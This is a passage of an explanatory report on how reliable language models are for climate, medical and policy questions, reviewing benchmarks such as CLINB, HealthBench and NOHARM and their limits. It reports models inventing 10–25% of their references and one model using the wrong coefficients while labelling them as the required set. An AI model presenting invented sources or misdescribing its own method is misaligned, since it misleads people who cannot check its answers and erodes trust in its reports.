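# How reliable are language models on high-stakes scientific questions in climate, biomedicine and policy?

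## What makes a scientific answer reliable, and when are the stakes high?

A language model is a computer system that answers questions in ordinary prose, one word at a time. Developers train it on large amounts of text, from climate papers to web forums, to predict the next word, and then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known example. On its own, a language model answers from patterns learned in training and stored in billions of numerical settings, rather than by looking facts up. It writes true and false sentences in the same fluent style.

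Most current products add to this basic design. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. In search-augmented answering, software looks up documents and adds their text to the model's input before the model answers.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes one such search system. The software converted each sentence in a set of scientific papers, and the user's question, into lists of numbers, then ranked the sentences by how closely their numbers matched the question's. It added key phrases from the best matches to the question and searched again, until it had 60 sentences. The model received these sentences with an instruction to use nothing else and to cite its sources. It still sometimes answered from its training, so search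 does not guarantee that an answer rests on the retrieved evidence.

### Five parts that can fail separately

An answer is correct if its statements are true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that would change what the reader does next. It is grounded if real, checkable sources support it. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, or how confident experts are. It is consistent if it gives the same answer when a question is reworded.

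Suppose an engineer planning a sea wall asks a model how much the sea will rise by 2100. The standard reference is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Its volunteer scientists review published research and attach graded terms to their findings, such as "likely", which means at least a 66% chance. In 2021, the IPCC gave a likely rise of 28 to 55 centimetres above the 1995–2014 average if emissions fall very fast, and 63 to 101 centimetres if emissions stay very high. It could not rule out a rise approaching two metres under very high emissions, because scientists don't yet understand well enough how quickly the ice sheets could break up.

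Here are four invented answers to the engineer.

| Invented answer | What fails |
|---|---|
| "Even if emissions fall very fast, the sea will likely rise 63 to 101 centimetres." | Correctness. The range is real but belongs to very high emissions. |
| "If emissions stay very high, the sea will likely rise 63 to 101 centimetres." | Completeness. The sentence is true, but the engineer learns nothing about lower emissions or the ice sheets. |
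| "28 to 55 centimetres if emissions fall very fast, 63 to 101 if they stay very high. You can be certain of these limits." | Calibration. The ranges match the IPCC's, but the IPCC calls them likely, which leaves up to one chance in three of a rise outside them. |
| "Likely 28 to 55 centimetres with very fast cuts and 63 to 101 with very high emissions, where nearly two metres is possible (Halvorsen Tide Register, 2024)." | Grounding. Every figure is right, and the Halvorsen Tide Register does not exist. |

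The engineer cannot detect a lack of steadiness from a single answer and would have to ask again, perhaps with a leading question such as "The sea will hardly rise this century, will it?" If the model now agrees that the rise will be slight, then its earlier answer, however good, depended on the phrasing. Calibration can also be judged properly only over many answers, since a model that is usually right when it is confident can still make a confident mistake.

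The invented source is the hardest of these failures to notice. The engineer's figures are correct this time, but the engineer can't check them against a source that doesn't exist, and the next answer with a citation that looks just as credible may get the figures wrong too.

### The errors that experts found

Real errors are messier than the four in the table, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues worked with practising scientists to classify them. Two researchers wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the answers. They and a model developer labelled the errors, and the whole team sorted the labels into 20 error patterns under seven headings. To test the scheme, the team recruited ten more scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center, who each asked twelve questions about three of their own papers.

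| Kind of error | An example from the study |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | The system gave differences between a simulation and other results of under 2% and up to 16%. The paper's range was 1% to 14%. |
| Hallucination (an invented statement or source) | The system expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem". The letters stand for blade vortex interaction. |
| Incomplete answer | The system named four measurements of a microphone's performance and left out the test conditions, without which the measurements mislead. |
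| Misread question | To a question about how manufacturers make a type of lens, the system replied with its properties and uses. |
| Failed synthesis | The system described a theme of "all three papers" when it had four in front of it. |
| Poor formatting | A simple question about a paper's main proposition got a long reply about justifications and impact. |
| System failure | The system reported that a paper lacked numerical results. They were in a table on page 8. |

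Martin-Boyle and colleagues distinguish incorrect answers from incomplete ones because the remedies differ. A false statement needs to be checked against the source. An omission may need only a follow-up question, but readers often have no reason to suspect that something is missing. One scientist asked about the main limitations of a modelling approach and got a sensible passage on the computing power it requires. The passage left out the paper's central point, that the number of combinations grows exponentially, which is why the approach needs so much computing power.

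The misread questions pose a similar problem. The scientist who asked about the lenses said that "none of it's wrong" but that the reply still didn't answer the question. A grader who checks statements one at a time would pass such a reply.

The most useful result is that, without a checklist, nine of the ten scientists did not notice invented citation details. In the opening part of each session, they read the answers and commented freely. All ten spotted wrong answers and omissions, but the only one who noticed invented citation details did so by chance, on seeing a mistake in their own name. The researchers then gave them a checklist based on the scheme. With it, eight scientists found invented citation details according to the paper's table, although the text names only five. Part of the gain may come from reading the answers a second time, since every scientist did the free reading first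 and there was no comparison group. The scientists had also written the papers under discussion, and a reader who had not would have much less chance of catching a false reference.

The kinds of error should carry over to other systems better than their frequencies do. The study used Mixtral-8x7B, a small model that runs on local machines and was already old when the study appeared, and a narrow sample of ten volunteers from one research centre. The scheme also has no category for misplaced confidence or for answers that change with the wording, so these need separate tests.

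### What raises the stakes

The stakes are high when a wrong answer could cause harm that is serious or hard to undo. A town that builds its sea wall too low cannot raise it cheaply, and a patient who stays at home with a heart attack may die. Many other wrong answers, such as the wrong date for a volcanic eruption, do little harm.

The stakes rise further when the asker cannot check the answer, as is usual when someone consults an expert. One of the NASA scientists worried about this with incomplete answers, since only a person who had read a paper closely would know that the system had skipped a section. Some questions, which can be called verification-poor, are hard for anybody to check. No quick test can settle how high the sea will be in 2100 or whether a tax will change what people eat over twenty years, so the best available answer is an expert assessment of the evidence.

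The stakes also depend on how many people a model reaches. A doctor's mistaken belief can mislead that doctor's patients, but a fault in a widely used model can recur in every conversation on the subject. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people a day turned to ChatGPT with healthcare questions in January 2026, and one in four of its 800 million regular users did so each week. By July, OpenAI put the weekly figure above 300 million, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026). If each of those 40 million daily users asked one question, a hypothetical error rate of one dangerously wrong answer in a thousand would give 40,000 people a dangerous answer every day.

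Independent studies also find that many people use chatbots for health information. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the American health-policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of US adults had done so in the past year. Most of them wanted quick advice, and some had trouble affording or reaching a doctor. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* studied 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a volunteer panel in the United States. Health was the largest subject, at about one conversation in ten, and its share peaked around five and six in the morning, when few doctors' offices are open.

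Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports for the Pew Research Center that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. This measures satisfaction, not accuracy, because a person who cannot check an answer will also find a fluent wrong one helpful, at least for a while.

Public officials have also taken up these tools, though estimates of how many use them vary between surveys. In Britain, *The Alternative People Survey 2026* (Re:State, 2026), a think tank's survey with 1,747 responses, found that AI use among officials rose from 30% to 82% in a year. *Adopt, Innovate, Transform* (Otto and Donaghy, 2026) found 63% personal use in August and September 2025 among 2,067 members of a union for civil service managers and professionals. The gap between 30% and 63% in the same year is a reason to trust the direction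 of the rise more than its exact size. In the United States, *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (Makridis) reports Gallup's finding that 43% of public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, and 21% used it daily or several times a week.

Few of these officials are asking a chatbot to settle policy. Otto and Donaghy found that nine in ten British civil servants who had come across AI at work cited only basic, personal use, and that the most common application was processing documents and information. But a summary of the evidence is also an answer to a scientific question. If the model omits the one study that contradicts the others, a minister reading the summary has no sign that it is missing.

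### Three ways to grade an answer

Most claims about how well models do come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a set way of grading the answers. The simplest design is multiple choice, in which the model picks from four or five options and software checks its choice against a key. The test is easy to repeat and gives an unambiguous score. But picking "63 to 101 centimetres" from a list is easier than producing it, and the engineer with the sea wall had no list to offer. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. The chosen letter also comes without caveats or sources, so the test measures little besides correctness, and it fails to measure correctness on questions where the key is wrong.

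An expert rubric suits open-ended answers. Experts write or check a list of points that a good answer should contain, and the grader awards marks for each. For the sea-level question, the list might include both emissions cases, the word "likely", the ice sheets and a real source. A rubric catches omissions, which multiple choice cannot, but it misses whatever its writers did not think to include. If the list did not require a real source, the answer that cites the Halvorsen Tide Register would get full marks. The free readings at NASA suggest that experts overlook this kind of fault unless prompted to look for it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also saw their scientists prioritize different errors, so two panels could write different rubrics for the same question. Expert time is also scarce. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a survey by van der Lee and colleagues of research in which people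 graded computer-written text, where only 28% of the studies used experts in the subject.

Because of that cost, many researchers now use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, often against a rubric that experts wrote. It can mark thousands of answers in an afternoon. It is weak at catching plausible falsehoods, because a judge trained on much the same text as the model it grades may share that model's mistakes. Among the studies that Martin-Boyle and colleagues review, Kamalloo and colleagues found that automated graders struggled to detect hallucinations, and SciEx, which presents a set of university exam questions, found that a model judge could approximate instructors' marks but still needed expert oversight. Both studies predate the models of 2026, and judges have improved since. The sensible check is still to have experts grade a sample of the same answers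 and report how often the judge agrees with them.

These methods test steadiness only if the tester asks the same question in several wordings. A benchmark that asks each question once can give a steady model and an unsteady one the same score.

A score also applies only to the model tested, at the time it was tested. In December 2026 the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 family. Most graded studies of climate, medical and policy questions tested models from 2025 or early 2026, because finding experts, grading answers and publishing the results takes longer than the gap between model releases. Older scores will therefore tend to understate what the newest models know, but only a new test can establish whether a particular fault, such as inventing references, has gone away.

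## How well do models answer questions about climate?

Language models have improved quickly at answering climate questions. In 2023 they wrote clear but thin answers. By late 2025 the best models beat answers that climate researchers had prepared with help from a weaker model, and in 2026 one model solved nearly all of a large set of textbook problems in atmospheric science. Researchers have also found models inventing references, misreading charts, using standard methods where they aren't valid and giving farmers advice too general to use.

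### Good style, weaker substance

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test, from the autumn of 2023, using 300 questions. A hundred were popular Google searches, a hundred were climate myths rewritten as questions, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, generated the rest from Wikipedia articles. Seven models answered each question in three or four sentences. Three people with a relevant education rated every answer on four dimensions of presentation (style, clarity, correct language and tone) and four of substance (accuracy, specificity, completeness and how well it conveyed scientific uncertainty).

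Nearly all the models wrote fluently, but all of them did worse on substance. In a follow-up that November, GPT-4 averaged 4.43 for correct language, 3.77 for accuracy and only 2.72 for completeness. It is hard to be complete in three or four sentences, but the models also used that space poorly. Asked whether an ice age is coming, one model correctly answered no, but most of its reply consisted of general remarks about heatwaves and rising seas. An expert might have cited temperature records instead. When the researchers described their criteria in GPT-4's instructions, its completeness score rose slightly, to 2.97, while its clarity score fell from 4.34 to 4.24.

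The raters caught more faults when GPT-4 gave them a critique of each answer. Critiques of an answer's substance came with supporting passages from Wikipedia. Bulian and colleagues tested the critiques on 30 answers they had written with a known fault in each. At least two of the three raters caught the fault in 77% of the answers with the critiques, and in 60% without them.

They also checked whether Wikipedia supported the main statements in GPT-4's answers. This support did not correlate with the raters' scores for accuracy or completeness, and a fully supported answer can still omit the information the reader most needs.

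### Long answers to real questions

Two years later, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities set a harder test in *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025). They took their questions from the logs of a public climate chatbot. One user asked how a well-known set of climate simulations works and which models it contains. The questions covered six subjects, including extreme weather, climate finance and ways of cutting emissions. Authoritative sources could settle about 36% of them, another 35% required technical skill, and scientists still debate the remaining 29%.

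Three groups of people built the test.

| Group | Members | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Six senior academics, five of them climate scientists with lead roles in IPCC or US national assessments | Chose the questions, corrected the rubrics and regraded 72 comparisons |
| Experts | 40 active researchers, mostly doctoral students and people with recent doctorates | Prepared 92% of the human-edited answers and did the main human grading of the models |
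| Advocates | 17 people from Climate Fresk, an organisation that runs public workshops on IPCC reports | Prepared the other 8% and helped to compare the answers |

The Experts and Advocates edited drafts from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, into illustrated answers of up to 500 words with references. They then compared answers in pairs and recorded which was better and why. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro used these 8,654 judgements to draft a rubric for each question, which the Scientists then corrected. One draft rubric, for a question about limiting warming, omitted scenarios in which the temperature passes the target before falling back. Others were overconfident, as the published literature can be when positive findings crowd out negative ones, or were written as if a muddled question were clear.

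Six models then answered every question with search switched off. Huebscher and colleagues also entered the best-ranked human-edited answer to each question, which they call the hybrid. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model judge, used the rubric to compare two answers at a time. These comparisons produced Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. A 200-point lead means winning about three comparisons in four. The table shows the five strongest entries, with scores comparable only within a column.

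| Entry | Model judge | Experts | Scientists (72 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 1150 | 906 | 1040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 1018 | 950 | 959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 969 | 1015 | 943 |
| Hybrid (people with Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 945 | 1015 | 910 |
| *Margin of error* | *about ±20* | *about ±20* | *±110 to ±145* |

Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first or tied for first, whoever did the grading. GPT-5's rank is much less certain, because the model judge placed it at the top and the Experts placed it at the bottom. The Scientists regraded 72 of the comparisons on which the Experts and the judge had disagreed, and largely agreed with the judge. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the Experts had grown used to Gemini's style while editing its drafts. GPT-5's answers were terser, used more mathematical notation and included no images.

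That explanation is plausible, but 72 comparisons are too few to confirm it. The margins of error in the Scientists' column are so wide that GPT-5's lead over the hybrid could be due to chance. The Scientists also belong to the team that designed the test, and they saw only disputed cases. A terse answer full of notation may be worse for an ordinary reader, in which case the Experts were partly right. The Experts did agree with the judge when they rated knowledge alone, placing GPT-5 well above the hybrid, at 975 against 831. Their ratings of the two systems differed most on images, where the hybrid scored 1486 and GPT-5 scored 633.

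Huebscher and colleagues conclude that the leading models match or exceed people at doctoral level in knowledge and presentation. The test supports a narrower conclusion, that the best models beat researchers who were editing a weaker model's drafts. Nobody answered without a model's help, and a climate scientist with a day to consult the literature might have done better than both the models and the assisted researchers. Effort also seems to have mattered, since the Experts rated the Advocates' answers above those from every other source, including their own, and the Advocates had worked much more with the editing tool.

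### References that did not exist

The models that scored well for knowledge also invented 10% to 25% of their references. OpenAI's o3 invented the largest share, about a quarter, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave the most references and the most valid ones. When the researchers required images, the models invented 50% to 80% of the image links.

These figures come from models that had to give web addresses from memory. A chatbot that searches can copy an address from a page it has retrieved, so its rate could be quite different. Huebscher and colleagues planned to test such systems next.

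The figures also measure only whether a link leads to a real page, not whether the page supports the claim. The software couldn't access up to half of the sources, often because of a paywall. With a rubric, the model judge was less strict in following the general instruction to disregard claims that had no reference, and it often gave high marks to unsupported statements that matched the expected points.

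### Calculations

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 436 textbook problems. The models wrote a short computer program for each problem, and the researchers ran the programs and accepted any result within 5% of the reference answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, got 97.6% right. The weakest general-purpose model, the older Qwen-2.5-72B, got 41.1%. Changing the numbers or rewording the problems barely changed the scores, which is good evidence that the models were solving the problems rather than reciting remembered answers.

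The study also measured how much multiple choice raises a model's score. On a separate set of 670 problems, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right option 94.5% of the time, but computed the right answer only 60% of the time when it was not given the options. Part of that gap came from lucky guesses and faulty answer keys. After the researchers allowed for both, multiple choice still added 12 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Some responses show how the options helped. The model calculated a wrong value that was not among them, then chose the nearest one.

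Textbook problems usually signal which method to use. Ran and colleagues changed one condition in a problem so that the standard solution no longer applied. They counted failures only where the model could solve the original version. The weakest model failed 36% of the altered problems and the strongest failed 3%. The hardest alterations pushed a standard approximation outside the range in which it holds, and models solved those problems in only 42% of attempts. In the clearest case, seven of the nine models and settings tested returned the number that the researchers had predicted for a solver who missed the change.

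Every model did poorly on one ordinary problem, which was to work out how pollution from a chimney spreads on a "totally overcast night" using a specified set of coefficients. Only two of 48 attempts succeeded. DeepSeek-V4-pro treated the night air as stable, although thick cloud slows the cooling of the ground and leaves the air neutral. GPT-5.5 used the wrong coefficients but labelled them as the required set, so an official who read only the written answer would have thought it had followed the instructions. Ran and colleagues present the case as an illustration and leave it out of their statistics on the strongest models, so it should not be treated as a typical result.

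The near-perfect score covers only problems with a single checkable answer, because Ran and colleagues excluded the rest. Many real environmental problems have several defensible answers. Only 19 of the 436 problems concern climate dynamics, while 116 concern the motion of the atmosphere. GPT-5.5 is among the newest models in any of these climate tests. None of the tests covers the leading models of December 2026, so it is unknown whether those models still fall into such traps.

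### Weighing evidence and reading charts

Reasoning models do well at calculation, which has definite intermediate steps, but IPCC authors must weigh studies that disagree, which is a less definite process. *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* (Lu, 2025) uses 612 conclusions from the IPCC's latest full assessment and the passages of evidence behind them. Lu removed the confidence label from each conclusion and asked models to choose low, medium or high. An earlier test had asked models to predict such labels without the evidence.

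The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini chose the IPCC's label 66% and 65% of the time. GPT-4o, which answers without a chain of thought, did so 58% of the time. These results are modest, because a program that always answered "high" would have been right about 55% of the time. The models beat that program by a wider margin on macro-F1, a measure that gives the three levels equal weight. The reasoning models scored 65% and 63% on it, GPT-4o scored 57%, and the always-high program would have scored 24%.

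When Lu withheld the evidence, accuracy fell to 57% and 58% for the two reasoning models and to 41% for GPT-4o, so all three had been using the evidence to some extent. They may also have remembered some of the labels, since the IPCC had published the assessment before the models' training data ended.

Lu then asked the models to write the conclusions themselves, and the reasoning models largely lost their advantage. DeepSeek-R1's wording overlapped somewhat more with the IPCC's, while o3-mini's results were about the same as GPT-4o's. The grading may have been too coarse to show a difference. GPT-4o graded all three models, including itself, and gave them nearly identical marks for faithfulness to the evidence, between 4.74 and 4.80. The study therefore supports using reasoning models to assign labels, but leaves open whether they write better summaries. They are also slower, with o3-mini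 taking about four times as long as GPT-4o on the same tasks.

Lu had to leave out the IPCC's charts, which contain much of the evidence. *MMClima* (Sheikh, Abid and colleagues, 2026) tests models with about 4,000 questions on charts and diagrams from sources such as the IPCC and the statistics website Our World in Data. One question asks at what level of warming a type of extreme event becomes more than 20% more intense, which can be read off the chart.

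GPT-5 had the best overall score, 71.9%, but its accuracy varied widely by question type. It answered 83.6% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, where random guessing would get about half right, and 73.2% of the multiple-choice questions. On open questions, where it had to give the value or trend itself, it was right only 59% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model than the Opus model in CLINB, fell from 85.7% on yes-or-no questions to 51.2% on open ones. People asking about a chart in a report will normally ask open questions, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. Both models date from 2025, and a smaller model graded the open answers, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

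Sheikh and colleagues also wrote more than 100,000 questions without charts. They tested 28 models on these, and the best was one they had trained further on questions from the same collection. It scored 78.2 on their combined scale, against 75.0 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-Chat and 69.7 for GPT-5-nano, a small version of GPT-5. They did not test the full-size GPT-5 on these questions. Further training on a subject can evidently help a modest model, but the test questions were so similar to the training material that the result is weak evidence that the model would do well on different ones. Some of the questions are also close to trivia, such as how strong Hurricane Rick was compared with the other storms of 2009.

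### What users ask

The questions in ClimaQA, a climate benchmark based on graduate textbooks, differ from those people ask chatbots. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compared 3,000 of the benchmark's questions with roughly 6,000 climate questions that people had put to chatbots. About 60% of the benchmark's questions asked for a fact, compared with about 20% of users' questions. The share of questions about atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark. Users often asked about climate policy and the move to cleaner energy, which the benchmark barely covered. They also wanted advice and help with writing, and their questions called for paragraphs or lists, while the benchmark's called for a short phrase or a multiple-choice letter.

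Even within atmospheric science, Liu and colleagues found that users asked for different kinds of help from those that the benchmark tests. However, their comparison used only one family of benchmark questions, and half of the user questions came from a climate chatbot for the French public. Other tests are broader. CLINB used real questions, though the scientists selected questions that matched their own expertise, and *Unfolding the Interdisciplinary Complexities of Climate Science* (2026) presents a benchmark spanning 19 disciplines. Still, a high score on textbook physics is poor evidence that a model can advise a town on flood defences or a household on its heating.

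### Advice for a particular farm

Climate advice is much harder to give when it depends on the place, as it does in farming. In *Question Answering in Climate Adaptation for Agriculture*, Nguyen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested three models from 2024 on 50 questions written by specialists, such as how to keep wheat profitable in south-eastern Australia in 2050. A good answer needs local rainfall and temperature projections, knowledge of the crop, and research on what has worked in the region. Each model answered once from its training alone and once with tools for looking up climate data and scientific literature.

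Thirteen climate scientists and agronomists graded the 300 answers on seven criteria, each worth up to three points. Only two answers got full marks, and another eight missed by one point. The standard was strict, since full marks required passing 21 separate checks, but the graders also described faults that would matter to a farmer.

Without the tools, the answers were often too general to act on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the experts predicted that a region would get warmer, but not by how much or how this would affect particular crops. Its more specific claims were sometimes wrong. They included made-up temperature limits for almond pollination and listed temperature as the only cause of sunburn in apples, although sunlight strength and leaf density also matter.

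With the tools, the models gave more specific answers but made new mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a 79% fall in exports as a fall in production, an error that could lead a grower to give up a viable crop. It also forecast 25 to 30 hot days around 2050 without giving the present number, so a reader could not tell how large the change was. All three models treated single years as typical of a whole projection period, which climate scientists advise against because individual years vary so much. When asked how accurate climate projections are, GPT-4o listed projections for several regions but did not answer the question.

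Access to data helped most when the model used it well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the data tools correctly in 96% of the cases experts checked. With access, its accuracy score rose from 1.23 to 1.59 out of 3, although its answers became harder to follow. Qwen 2.5 72B used the tools correctly in only 68% of cases, and its average score fell slightly.

The experts found accuracy hard to grade. Different experts regraded a fifth of the answers, and Nguyen and colleagues measured how well the two sets of grades agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement averaged 0.13, and for accuracy it was −0.11. The experts agreed more about the best and worst answers than about those in between, so the low overall quality of the answers is better supported than any small difference between models. The experts also could not see the data the models had retrieved, which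 made them more suspicious of precise local figures.

Model judges rated answers written with the tools about half a point higher, on average, than answers written without them, while the experts saw only a slight improvement. The experts marked answers down when the data behind them were wrong, but the model judges tended to accept such answers if they cited enough evidence.

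## How well do models answer medical and biomedical questions?

The leading language models now score close to the maximum on medical exam questions, and in several comparisons their written answers have scored higher than doctors'. But on realistic cases, models still leave out steps that a patient needs. In a 2026 test of recent systems, the weakest risked severe harm in about a quarter of cases and the strongest in about 3%. In research biology, models have outscored specialists on difficult laboratory questions, but some have failed to pick the right genes from a table.

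### Exam questions and new documents

A typical exam question describes a patient in one paragraph, includes every fact needed and offers four or five answers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models have saturated the traditional tests of medical knowledge, meaning their scores are too high to tell the best models apart.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how far such success depends on recognizing a familiar answer. They replaced the right option in multiple-choice medical questions with "none of the other answers". A model that had worked out the diagnosis should have selected this new option. On the 68 questions that remained after a clinician's review, all six models were less accurate after the change. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for the reasoning model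 DeepSeek-R1 and by about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning first.

The altered questions are probably harder for people too, because the test-taker has to rule out every diagnosis on the list. Pattern matching may therefore not explain the whole drop in accuracy. But if a model needs a list of options, its exam score overstates how well it will do with real patients. All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The newest models may lose less accuracy because they reason before they answer.

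Exam questions also circulate online and can end up in a model's training data. *BioPulse-QA* (Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 162 drug labels, clinical-trial documents and treatment guidelines published after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o drafted questions and answers from these documents, and clinical experts checked the drafts. The models received the relevant text with each question, so the test measured reading comprehension more than recall.

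On questions about drug labels, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.92 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.90, where 1 is a full match with the reference answer. Scores on clinical trial questions were much lower, with one at 0.36 even though the documents stated the answer directly. Rewording a question affected scores more than typing errors did, and changing the patient's age or sex made a negligible difference. The scoring measures overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words may lose marks. The models date from 2024, so the low score on trials may not apply to current ones.

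### Conversations graded by doctors

In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark meant to resemble the conversations people have with chatbots about health. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations in 49 languages. Each conversation ends with a message from a patient or health worker, and the model writes the reply.

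Every conversation has its own rubric, with about ten criteria on average. For a message about chest pain, a rubric might award marks for telling the person to call an ambulance and deduct them for suggesting an antacid. GPT-4.1 grades the reply against each criterion. According to HTN, the score is the reply's total marks divided by the maximum available. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1's grades agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades agreed with each other.

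OpenAI put its o3 model at 59.8% in 2025, against 32.0% for the older GPT-4o. Because an average can hide an occasional bad answer, OpenAI also put the same question to a model up to 16 times and kept only the lowest score. According to TechRound, the worst of 16 answers could score a third below the average, which would lower a 60% score to about 40%. Someone who asks about chest pain once gets only one of those answers and cannot tell whether it is a good one. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and at asking for missing information.

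In April 2026 OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which covers questions about patient care, medical paperwork and research. OpenAI made it difficult on purpose, with doctors trying to expose a model's weaknesses in about a third of the examples and the hardest conversations appearing 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. The April scores in the table come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, and the rest come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September model.

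| Who or what answered | Score (%) | Published |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 63.4 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 60.9 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 60.5 | September 2026 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, using GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 59.0 | April 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 58.1 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 56.4 | September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 52.1 | September 2026 |
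| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 48.1 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 47.0 | April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 43.8 | April 2026 |
| Doctors with web access and unlimited time | 43.7 | April 2026 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 36.1 | April 2026 |

The top score, GPT-6 Astra's 63.4% on HealthBench, is provisional. It comes from the launch announcement, and on 22 September OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) because it had configured the earlier evaluations wrongly. OpenAI also wrote the benchmark, ran the tests and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the rival Claude models, so small leads over competitors are weak evidence of a real difference. The rise in scores since April is too large to dismiss on those grounds, because OpenAI's main model gained about 15 points and newer models from Anthropic and Google also scored well above their predecessors.

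A second comparison, in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), used human graders. Doctors wrote replies to typical health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of doctors then compared these with models' replies, reviewing 3,500 in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users from May 2026, above the doctors on every criterion, and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed. This evidence is stronger than a score from a model judge, although OpenAI again ran the study itself. The result does not mean that the model would do better in a consulting room, because writing full replies to strangers' messages is a small part of most doctors' work.

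OpenAI also reported that the share of ChatGPT's health answers flagged for a possible factual error had fallen by 71% in two months. Without the starting rate, we can't tell how many wrong answers remain.

### What models leave out

Wu and colleagues designed NOHARM to measure how much harm a patient might suffer if a doctor followed a model's advice exactly. They chose 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from 4,356 written requests that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in 2023 and 2024. They changed details to protect the patients' privacy. The cases keep some of the irrelevant details and gaps of a real medical record, which exam writers tend to remove.

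For each case, the researchers assembled a long list of things a doctor might do, such as ordering a blood test, starting a drug or telling the patient when to come back. Eight language models suggested good and bad options, and physicians merged the duplicates and checked the rest, leaving 4,249 actions across all the cases. Three physicians from a panel of 29, all board-certified and 23 of them specialists, independently rated each action on a scale from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (leaving it out could cause severe harm). The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three had given the action the same extreme rating.

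One patient, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer, had reacted badly to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug. Her skin had turned blue and her blood pressure had become unstable. Her next dose was due in two weeks, and she wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, contacting her cancer doctor and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead at a slower rate, with other drugs to dampen the reaction. Wu and colleagues give Gemini's answer as an example of a weaker one.

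More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are less visible than the error just described. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 recent language models and four medical search tools. The search tools, which look up medical articles and guidelines before answering, had the lowest error rates, and the differences among them were not statistically significant.

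Wu and colleagues also found that doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so every model was safer than inaction. Only those cases contained an action that all three raters considered vital, which makes the worst model's result look more serious. If about 80% of its severe errors were omissions, and each occurred in a different case, then by a rough calculation it missed a vital action in about half of the cases that had one.

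Some of these omissions may reflect differences in what the models treated as part of the task. Many concerned advice to the patient or follow-up appointments, which a model might not have treated as required. Instructions to be complete raised the general-purpose models' scores but lowered those of the medical search tools. The model used as a judge also often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Even so, its grades agreed with physicians' grades as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

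Specialists also picked ten changes to each case that should not have affected the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases, though performance fell less for the medical search tools than for the general-purpose models.

The percentages do not predict how many patients would be harmed, because the cases were puzzling but seldom urgent, most raters worked in academic hospitals, and a real doctor would fill some of the gaps. In a trial within the same study, 101 doctors did better with AI help than without it. The large share of omissions matters most for a reader, because a missing test is harder to notice than a dangerous drug.

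### Finding the diagnosis step by step

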